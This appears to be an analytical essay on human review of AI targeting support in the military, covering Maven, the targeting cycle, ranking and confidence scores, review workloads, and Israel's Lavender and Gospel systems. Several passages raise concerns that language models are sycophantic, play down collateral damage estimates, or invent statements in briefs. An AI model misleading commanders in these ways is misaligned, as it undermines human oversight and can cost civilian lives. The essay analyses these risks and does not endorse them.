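# Human oversight of AI decision support in the military

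## Military decision support and the human's place in it

An AI decision support system is software that processes information and gives a person recommendations, rankings or options, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video, propose targets, compare plans of attack and brief commanders. Decision support programs date back to the 1970s. Early ones relied on decision trees that specialists built by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*), while current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The US military's main decision support platform is the Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

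Suppose an officer approves an air strike on a building. Software found the building in satellite images, ranked it above several hundred others, proposed the aircraft and the bomb, and drafted the summary on the officer's screen. The officer could have refused, but the software's role raises the question of who made the decision.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. While most American sensors were pointed at the compound, image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the car held three farm laborers who, by the survivor's account, were driving home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The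 US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. The commander gave the order, but the car came to the commander's attention because software detected it, and detecting a car does not establish that the people in it are a threat.

### Advisers and autonomous weapons

The United Nations describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, 2026, a newsletter about the software company Palantir). Maven does not meet this definition because a person must order the strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Maven also falls outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons.

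Wood and colleagues distinguish decision support systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets, and they warn that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. A program that counts trucks in a photograph and one that recommends which truck to bomb both advise people. Maven does both jobs, but a wrong count and a wrong recommendation call for different checks.

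Military writers usually describe the person's role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. (The best-known version is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Decision support contributes to the first three stages.) Three arrangements are common:

- **Human in the loop:** no action follows until a person approves it. An officer who must authorize each strike that Maven proposes is in the loop.
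- **Human on the loop:** the system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles in its automatic mode while a sailor watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with nobody approving or supervising the particular attack. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto radar transmitters, hits a target that no person picked.

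A decision support system has a human in the loop by definition, so the term "human in the loop" does not show whether the human is in control. It applies both to an officer who studies a target file for an hour and to one who approves the same file after ten seconds.

### The targeting cycle, step by step

The targeting cycle runs from setting aims, through finding, checking and approving targets, to striking them and assessing the result. American joint doctrine divides it into six phases. Staff work through these phases over days in a planned campaign, but may have only minutes when a target is about to move.

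The commander begins by deciding what the strikes should achieve, which kinds of target matter most, and what is off limits. Military lawyers help write the rules of engagement, and a policy adviser, often a diplomat serving at the headquarters, warns of political consequences. Software has played a smaller part in this phase than in any other.

Target development comes next, and software has changed it most. Intelligence analysts look for candidates and build a file on each, covering its location, its function and why losing it would hurt the enemy. Other analysts then vet the target, checking that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. Targeting officers and a lawyer separately validate it by checking whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools. In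 Maven, machine-learning models now do much of the searching. They classify objects in the incoming data and attach a confidence score to each possible detection, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Commanders can also have the system generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

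In the third phase, targeting officers match each target to a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft and munitions. In the fourth phase, a human commander, advised by the lawyer, either authorizes the strike or forwards the package to a higher authority, who must approve sensitive targets.

Units then plan and fly the mission, and aircrews or operators make whatever last checks they can. Finally, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again. Klare writes that the system can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. One round of targeting can therefore lead to the next with little human work in between.

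Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine how the steps might fit together. Analysts ask a system for targets, and it returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and damage estimates. A targeting analyst picks one and requests strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system flags that the revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The officer, the authorizing commander and the lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to people nearby.

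The people in this story make a hard choice, and the example is a favorable one because the software works as intended and shows the drawback of its own plan. Yet nearly all the information they weigh comes from the system, including the damage estimate and the list of available weapons. If the estimate is wrong, all three people can weigh it carefully and still make the wrong choice.

### The Maven Smart System

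Project Maven began in April 2017 with a narrow public purpose. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted image recognition software to review it first. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, told the Carnegie Endowment about a case in which five people stared at a drone feed all day and still missed much of what it showed. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specializes in combining data from incompatible sources, took over as the main contractor.

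"Maven" can now mean either Project Maven, the government program that includes software for recognizing targets in images, or the Maven Smart System, the platform where people see the results alongside other information. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of the platform. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has grown since. Drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents all feed one map. Possible targets appear in yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program. Stanley has said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

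Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven's daily work, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor also wanted to take AI beyond the intelligence branch and directly to the people running operations. A handover between two offices is slow and irritating, but it gives a second person a reason to look at the information. Removing it brings an obvious gain in speed and a possible loss of scrutiny that is harder to measure.

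The best public figures on performance come from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the output of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison shows a remarkable reduction in staff but does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

Large language models, which interpret and produce text, came later. In late 2024 Palantir brought Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Analysts could then ask the system questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of image detections, and request possible courses of action. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company,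 BBC told*. Someone reviewing an image detection can compare the yellow box with the photograph, whereas someone reviewing a brief sees a summary that has already left out some information.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators overrated Claude's part in the Iran campaign and that the platform around it mattered more. It also argues that even Maven is not best understood as an "AI targeting system", because its effects depend on the organization that uses it. That seems right, but it also means that defenders of the technology cannot treat the software's good performance as evidence that the people around it review its output properly.

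By late 2026 Maven was in routine use. Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a license that opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, on October 1. The Marines had already replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. NATO declared its own version fully operational in June, although Germany and France have not adopted the system for their national forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. In November Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million to give Maven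 to all its armed services, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

The platform's language models changed that same year, during a war. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25. On October 5, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

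Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven and said the department was still using the model, including in operations against Iran, in the week before the October statement. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has since said the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

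For oversight, the replacement of the model matters more than its exact date, because an analyst who has spent a year learning where one model tends to go wrong has to do so again with the next.

### Four conditions for effective review

Formal approval requires only that a person say yes, but effective review requires a person with the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different answer from the system's.

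**Information** means access to something besides the system's own conclusion, such as the underlying image and its date, the source of a report, or the candidates that did not make the list. A confidence score alone does not count, because it comes from the same software as the recommendation. **Time** means long enough to open that material and think about it, even when other recommendations are waiting. **Skill** means that the reviewer can judge the target unaided and knows how this particular software tends to fail. **Authority** means that an officer can hold up the strike by refusing it or asking for more checking, without damaging their career.

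All four must be present at once. A lawyer with full authority and long experience who has only the one-page brief can check its reasoning but not its facts. An analyst who has the image and can see that it is out of date achieves nothing if their superiors will not wait.

The test concerns what the reviewer could do, so counting refusals does not settle it. If a system's advice is good, competent reviewers and reviewers who have stopped reading will both accept nearly all of it. The revealing cases are those where the system was wrong and somebody had the chance to notice.

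### Who decides: the two positions

US officials hold that a person always decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift the data and humans always make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Sankar likewise calls targeting a process, not a choice left to the machine. A serious argument for this position is that analysts who no longer spend nearly all their time collecting data have more time for judgment, and that a commander who sees every source on one map may know more than a predecessor who worked from printouts. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor. However, its evidence is mostly about speed and headcount, and the time saved can go into examining each target more closely or into striking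 more targets.

Critics reply that most of the decision has been made by the time the officer is asked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it" and that their recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. Nilza Amaral of the London research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The destruction of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war drew attention to that fear. But the critics' claim also needs proof. Before Maven, a staff of officers with their own habits and blind spots framed a commander's choices, and commanders rarely had time to redo that work either.

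Officials and critics are partly talking about different things. Officials mean the order to strike, which a person gives, while critics mean the content of that order, much of which now comes from software, so both can be right about the same strike. They disagree about whether the person giving the order would catch a bad recommendation, and this can't be determined from the wording of the rules or the number of targets struck.

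## How software sets the options before a person decides

An officer can catch a bad recommendation only if the screen shows some sign of the fault, and software now processes much of the material before the officer sees it. When Katrina Manson was reporting on Maven in 2023 and 2024, its builders counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. Manson told Hendrix that computers were replacing the human at three of those points, and that at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still gave the final order.

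### Which data enter

The first selection of data happens before any algorithm runs. A platform like Maven works only with what a sensor recorded or a person entered, so an empty patch of map can mean that nothing is there or that no drone flew over it. An approver with only the map can't tell which. False data also look the same as true data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could feed a system spoofed sensor readings or corrupt its training data.

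That material is mostly images in which people have marked and labeled objects such as trucks and tanks. Project Maven first gave the job to volunteers from the armed services. They were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures, Manson told The Wire China. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has overseen part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. An officer looking at a box marked "tank" cannot tell how well this work was done.

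### What the filter removes

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) receives millions of detections a day and uses AI to sift them, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). Sifting requires a confidence threshold, and detections below it don't reach the analyst.

A model might search for 50 rocket launchers among a district's 10,000 vehicles. At a low threshold, it finds 45 of the launchers but also flags 100 ordinary trucks, so most of its list is wrong. At a higher threshold, it finds 30 launchers and flags 10 trucks. An officer would reasonably trust the second list more because most of it is correct, but it omits 20 launchers and nothing on the screen shows this. Whoever sets the threshold in the software is making a command decision, because they are choosing between more strikes on trucks and more surviving launchers.

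Maven's early accuracy figures seem to contradict one another. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy for the first algorithm a week into combat trials in the Middle East. But early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. The gap may be due to the different locations or to different measures of accuracy. In the low-threshold case above, for example, the model finds 90 percent of the launchers, but about 70 percent of its alerts are wrong. An unreliable detector can still be useful. During one raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed.

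In the best-known comparison with people, which is now old, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*. Results varied widely by place because the training footage was mostly of desert. In the Philippines, against a green background, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, the models failed on tanks and on objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent until vendors retrained the models on new satellite images. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, drawing on the same book, adds that images from the system in Ukraine were off by as much as 50 meters, which in a town can mean a different building.

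Maven is very probably better now, and CSIS writes that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises. However, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer overall score, and Manson describes accuracy against ships in the Pacific as still short of what anyone would want. Even a newer overall score would be of little use to an approving officer, who needs to know how accurate the model is for the particular kind of object, terrain and season. The Ukrainian figures show how far that accuracy can fall below the average.

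### Ranking and its objective

The software then ranks whatever passes the filter by an objective, a rule that turns each item into a number. Public accounts of Maven don't give its rules, but more is public about a Swedish prototype. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that places up to 16 platoons at 14 locations to stop an advancing enemy. With 16 platoons there are more than two billion billion possible placements. The program starts with 256, simulates the battle for each, and makes new placements by altering and combining the better ones. With ten platoons it evaluates about 4,500 in all. It then groups similar plans and displays the ten best groups.

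The ranking rule, in simplified form, is:

score = 1.1 × (enemy strength that gets through) − 0.2 × (own strength that survives)

The plan with the lowest score ranks first, and one unit of strength is a full armored battalion. The two weights determine how many of one's own losses are acceptable in return for stopping more of the enemy. Stopping an extra tenth of a battalion lowers the score by 0.11, while losing half a battalion of one's own raises it by 0.10, so a plan that makes this trade ranks higher. Some commanders would agree with that ranking, but others, with a second battle to fight next week, would not. The display gives each group a rank and a color for its score, but it doesn't show how the formula weighs enemy forces stopped against one's own losses. It also doesn't show that the simulation ignores terrain and weather, or that the formula has no term for civilians.

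A system's ranking objective is harder to defend when the system ranks people. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system gives each person a risk score based on inputs that include calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. But in a war, many people change address because bombs have destroyed their homes. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it belongs to a fighter on the run or a father whose family has been displaced.

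A system's objective can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns during training to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones. Some considerations never get a number. An article in War on the Rocks gives the hypothetical case of a senior enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. A policy adviser might well object to the strike, but a ranking by military value would put the commander near the top and omit the talks.

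### Twelve plans, three on the screen

Suppose there are twelve feasible ways to attack a command post in a town. The software ranks them by expected damage to the target and displays the top three. The commander also cares about civilians and, in this example, would give up five points of damage to avoid one expected civilian death. A plan's value to the commander, U, is therefore expected damage minus five times expected civilian deaths. The legal test of proportionality is not a formula like this, but the example needs some consistent way to compare plans.

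| Plan | Expected damage (percent) | Expected civilian deaths | U | On screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 12 | 35 | Yes |
| B | 92 | 9 | 47 | Yes |
| C | 90 | 6 | 60 | Yes |
| D | 84 | 1 | 79 | No |
| E to L | Under 75 | Varies | Under 75 | No |

A faultless commander ignores the ranking, works out U correctly for all three plans and picks C. Plan D, perhaps the same strike at night when the workshop next door is empty, would have been better, but it came fourth. The general expression is:

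loss = U(best of all) − U(best shown)

The loss here is 79 − 60, or 19 points. It cannot be negative, because every plan on the screen is also one of the twelve. Choosing carefully among the three cannot reduce it, and refusing all three doesn't help if leaving the command post alone is worth less than 60. The commander could ask for more plans, but would need a reason to suspect that a better one exists.

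A hurried commander who takes the top plan gets 35 points, 44 fewer than D would give. The commander's own mistake accounts for 25 of those 44 points, and the shortlist accounts for the other 19. Better training, more time and measures against automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants) all address the commander's mistake.

Much of the writing on this subject makes a psychological claim instead. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that ranking, framing and narrowing constrain independent judgment. Danish researchers quoted in Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* similarly hold that a short list makes it hard to choose anything outside it. Both may well be right, but the loss of 19 points doesn't depend on either effect, because the faultless commander in the example has perfectly independent judgment and still loses them.

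The loss is zero whenever the best plan makes the list, and a ranking close to the commander's own priorities will usually put it there. Designers can also vary the list. If third place went to the plan with the fewest expected deaths among those doing at least 80 percent damage, plan D would appear, eliminating the loss. Schubert and colleagues add variety by grouping similar plans, since ten near-copies of one plan would leave little to choose between. They also advise against displaying just the top plan, because the commander could then only accept or reject it. But a longer list does not always add useful options. In their test with seven platoons, only two of the 51 groups contained a plan that stopped the enemy, so eight of the ten plans displayed failed to do so.

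### Summaries, confidence scores and defaults

The program summarizes the listed plans for the commander. In the seven-platoon test, the summary of the top group averaged 14 different plans, so it put 4.57 infantry platoons and 0.29 tank platoons at one location, which no commander could order. The program can also give the best plan in detail, but the summary doesn't show how the other 13 differ.

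Wording also affects decisions. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1981. People choose differently between the same outcomes depending on whether the description stresses gains or losses. A screen can show a plan as having a 94 percent chance of harming no civilians or a 6 percent chance of harming some. Both are accurate, and whoever wrote the template chose which one appears for every strike. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is about civilian uses of AI, goes further, arguing that a system exercises authority before any final decision by defining what the decision is about, as when risk becomes a probability, and that the resulting options are "not a neutral menu".

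Graphic choices can have similar effects. Maven's developers had to decide whether to mark a detected person with a box or a blob, Manson told Hendrix. A blob may cover an object on the person's shoulder that could be a weapon. The earliest markers also flickered, because the software assessed each video frame separately and recognized the object in some frames but not others. Operators found this so distracting that they stopped using the tool. A steady marker is easier to watch, but the flicker gave operators a rough sign of the model's uncertainty.

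Confidence scores are supposed to show how reliable a detection is. A score of 90 percent should mean that about nine in ten detections with that score are correct, but this has to be tested in conditions similar to those where the system is used. A model tuned in the desert could give shapes in the snow a score of 90 percent and be right about only a third of them, and the officer would see the same number in both places. The score also covers only the object and not the people inside it, which was the problem with the car at Barisha. An officer who sees a single score beside a proposed target may assume it covers both.

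A default is the option that takes effect if the user changes nothing, such as a preselected weapon or a highlighted plan. A layout makes disagreeing harder if accepting takes one click and refusing takes a typed explanation. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who started out skeptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each item (GZERO Media, 2026), though the targets may all have been sound.

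### When the reviewer reads the same database

Armed forces count on a second check to catch what the first one missed. How much it catches depends on where the reviewer gets the facts. Suppose that a system misses 2 percent of disqualifying facts, such as a clinic's having moved into a former barracks, and that a human reviewer misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is:

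0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

Out of 10,000 such facts, the system misses 200, the reviewer catches 180 of those, and 20 get through.

Suppose that the system and the reviewer read the same database, and that the system misses a fact because the database lacks it. The chance that the reviewer also misses it is then close to 100 percent instead of 10, and the joint miss approaches 0.02 × 1, or 2 percent. Nearly all of the 200 get through, about ten times as many as before. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis that dates the wall between the Minab school and the neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound to between 2013 and 2016. A database entry from before the wall was built would mislead both the software and the analyst.

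Most real cases lie in between. If gaps in the database cause half of the system's misses, the joint miss is about 1.1 percent.

Making the reviewer more careful does little here. Halving the reviewer's misses would cut the joint miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent if the checks were independent, but would leave it at 2 percent if the reviewer relies on the software's screen. Adding a third and a fourth reviewer at the same screen would not lower that rate. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of disqualifying facts but works from a separate, fresh photograph would lower it to 0.6 percent.

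These rates are invented, and public accounts of Maven give no real ones. Maven's design could raise or lower them. It shows satellite images and intercepted calls on the same map, so an analyst who compares them has an independent check. But when two records disagree, the software may resolve the conflict while merging them, before anyone looks.

### What language models add

A language model can produce a sentence that has no source as easily as one that does. Evidence on how often this happens in military use is thin and mixed. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported such invented statements in Air Force trials. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that organizers of DASH 3, a later experiment in the same series, watched for them and observed none. The colonel in charge still warned about models that lack training in military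 jargon. Manson told NPR (2026) of a claim that the military can rein in the capacity for error "rather well", and added that this needs continual testing. GZERO Media reports that by May, Manson judged that the US military did not yet have sufficient fixes for either invented statements or sycophancy.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. An analyst who types "confirm that this is a command post" may get a different answer from one who types "what is this building?" Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a system might play down a collateral damage estimate when an accurate one would complicate the mission. They note that researchers have observed sycophancy in experiments with leading models, which makes it plausible in operations, but they give no rate. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson mentions one precaution, which is to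 have the model check its answer before giving it. That may remove careless errors, but a model that checks its answer against the same documents can repeat any errors they contain.

Models are also inconsistent, so two headquarters could ask the same model the same question and receive different briefs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models in military decisions, lists inherent unpredictability among the main risks.

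The hardest failure to catch is a summary that misleads without inventing anything. For example, three reports might describe the same building. The first, from March, lists it as a possible command post, based on one source. The second mentions vehicles of unknown type. The third records no activity on the latest drone pass. A model condenses them to "The building serves as a command post and receives vehicle traffic." Each part of that sentence is based on a report, and it reads better than the originals, but it omits the word "possible", the date, the reliance on a single source and the lack of activity on the drone pass.

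*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a system for Brazil's armed forces in which every recommendation carries a justification that users can trace to the data consulted. This would expose an invented claim, because its link would lead to no supporting data. It would work less well for an omission, such as the drone pass left out of the summary, because a reviewer who follows the summary's links finds only the data it used. According to MeriTalk, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has started training commercial models on its own past reporting, which should help them with jargon. But if an old report is wrong, a model trained on it may repeat the error in what looks like independent confirmation.

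### The objection from human staffs

Staff officers framed commanders' choices long before AI systems such as Maven, and a staff that wants one plan approved can present it alongside two weak ones. Human analysts rely on the same databases, drop the word "possible" from their reports and tell generals what they want to hear. If this is true, software that filters information and frames options may be no worse than the human staff work that preceded it.

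The Air Force's experiments support this objection. In DASH 3, human teams took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tools took less than a minute and reached 97 percent, Henley writes. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans did. The comparison somewhat favors the machines, since it sets the best tools against ordinary human performance, and human operators had to add the weather by hand. A viable plan would also work without necessarily being the one the commander would most want. Still, if about half of a staff's plans fail, the staff probably leaves out some very good ones. A fair comparison would set the 19 lost points against the loss from a human shortlist, which is not zero.

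Software differs from a human staff in how many options it produces. In the earlier DASH 2 experiment, which matched weapons to targets, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Not all of the solutions would have worked, and a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Nobody will read 300 solutions to one problem, so a second piece of software has to pick the few that a person sees.

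Software is also more uniform than human staffs. Two staffs tend to make different mistakes, and one may catch the other's. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, and commands that share a threshold or a ranking rule will overlook the same things. But a repair can spread just as widely, and faster than anyone could retrain a thousand staff officers. In DASH 2, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

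Software can also be harder to question than a staff officer. A commander can ask a major what the briefing left out and why. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this kind of learning would be impossible if a system nominated targets in a way nobody could trace. That applies to large learned models, but much less to a formula like the Swedish one, which is easier to inspect than an officer's reasoning. Manson also heard the opposite argument from people who pointed out that Maven tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace what the system used. Such a record would help investigators identify the image that led to a nomination, but it would not by itself explain why the model took the object for a launcher.

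Software is easier to question than a staff in one respect. A commander who suspects that it has shown the wrong three plans can ask for the other nine, or for a new ranking by civilian harm, and could have the answer in seconds, while a tired staff might need all night. The commander would still need just as long to read the nine additional plans.

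## How much review is possible at high volume

The US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each targeting decision could have taken much longer than that if people worked on many targets at once, just as a car plant that finishes a car every minute spends far longer than a minute on each one. An article in War on the Rocks treats the 86 seconds as the time available for each decision, which would hardly be enough for a reviewer to open the image behind a target and check its date.

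### The arithmetic of review

Targeting teams also work side by side, and they can prepare many fixed targets before a war starts. The number of teams that a given pace requires is:

teams needed = targets × review time ÷ available time

At 30 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Finishing in one day requires 21 teams working around the clock, and reviewing 5,000 targets a day requires 105. If each team has an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer, all working eight-hour shifts, 21 teams require 189 people and 105 teams require 945. The 86-second figure is correct only for a headquarters with a single team.

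Reviewing targets in advance lowers the requirement further. One team could review all 1,000 targets in the month before the war, although some files would be weeks old by the time of the strike and someone would have to check them again first.

The headquarters needs more than 21 teams if targets arrive unevenly, because 21 teams are busy almost every minute and a burst of work creates a queue. If half the day's targets arrive within six hours, it needs 42 teams during those hours. Extra teams don't help a general who must personally authorize every strike. That general still has 86 seconds per target, unless other officers are allowed to approve some of them.

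Review time depends on staffing and the number of strikes ordered as well as on software. If software raises the number of targets from 1,000 to 5,000 a day and the headquarters keeps its 21 teams, the review time per target falls from 30 minutes to six. Commanders could keep the 30 minutes by adding teams or ordering fewer strikes.

### What Maven's figures measure

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterward, according to Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, attributes the larger number to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who spoke of identifying and hitting 5,000 targets a day. Neither account gives the number of people who would check the targets. Actual use has been far lower. 13,000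 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, which eight teams could review at half an hour per target.

It is also unclear how much of the first day's total was due to Maven. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but Manson told Hendrix that a thousand targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

Manson is concerned that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it. The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" on one target after another is only one example. The formula gives the time a reviewer could have, but a reviewer with 30 minutes can still click "accept" after two seconds.

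*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps with more than 2,000 in an older cell. The older cell was a demanding benchmark. The study describes it as "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history", as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. But the corps was working in exercises, where choosing a wrong target killed nobody and the enemy's deceptions were only as good as the organizers made them.

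The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, and it leaves out people elsewhere who label images and maintain the software. Some later accounts also overstate it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference is in the number of staff.

If the output is the same, each target now gets about a hundredth of the human labor it used to. Much of the lost labor was probably clerical work, such as retyping. Army Times quotes the study describing the older process as manual and prone to error at every step, from collecting data to matching munitions. But some of those 2,000 people also looked at the targets.

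The army could move the 1,980 people no longer needed into review. In three shifts, they could keep 220 three-person teams on duty at all hours, enough to give each of 5,000 daily targets about an hour. But many of them would lack the training, and experienced target analysts and military lawyers are scarce. The corps has been aiming for volume instead. Army Times reports that its ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Not all of those would be strikes, but a cell of 20 that did nothing else could give each decision only 72 seconds of one person's time.

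### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed evidence about review at high volume comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend buildings, tunnels, rocket sites and other places to strike. The Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that an analyst vets the recommendations and a senior officer then adds those that pass to the target bank, a store of approved targets.

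Lavender, which recommends individuals as targets, was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gives almost everyone in Gaza a risk score from 1 to 100. Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, was the first public account of the system. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted targeting officers when a marked person entered the family home.

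Israel ran short of targets in earlier wars in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) reports that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had nothing of military value left to strike after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new software system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. His comparison is between a peacetime rate and a wartime one. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, Israel struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. The shortage of targets had limited how long a bombing campaign could last, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard, and the software removed that limit. One member of the targeting staff told +972 Magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets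 they generated.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists, which held up to 37,000 people, without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, only to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The only other check was an estimate of civilian deaths.

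This check could hardly catch the most common mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, all of whom would pass. Ten minutes on the same check would have caught no more of these errors, because the reviewer needed to find out who was holding the phone.

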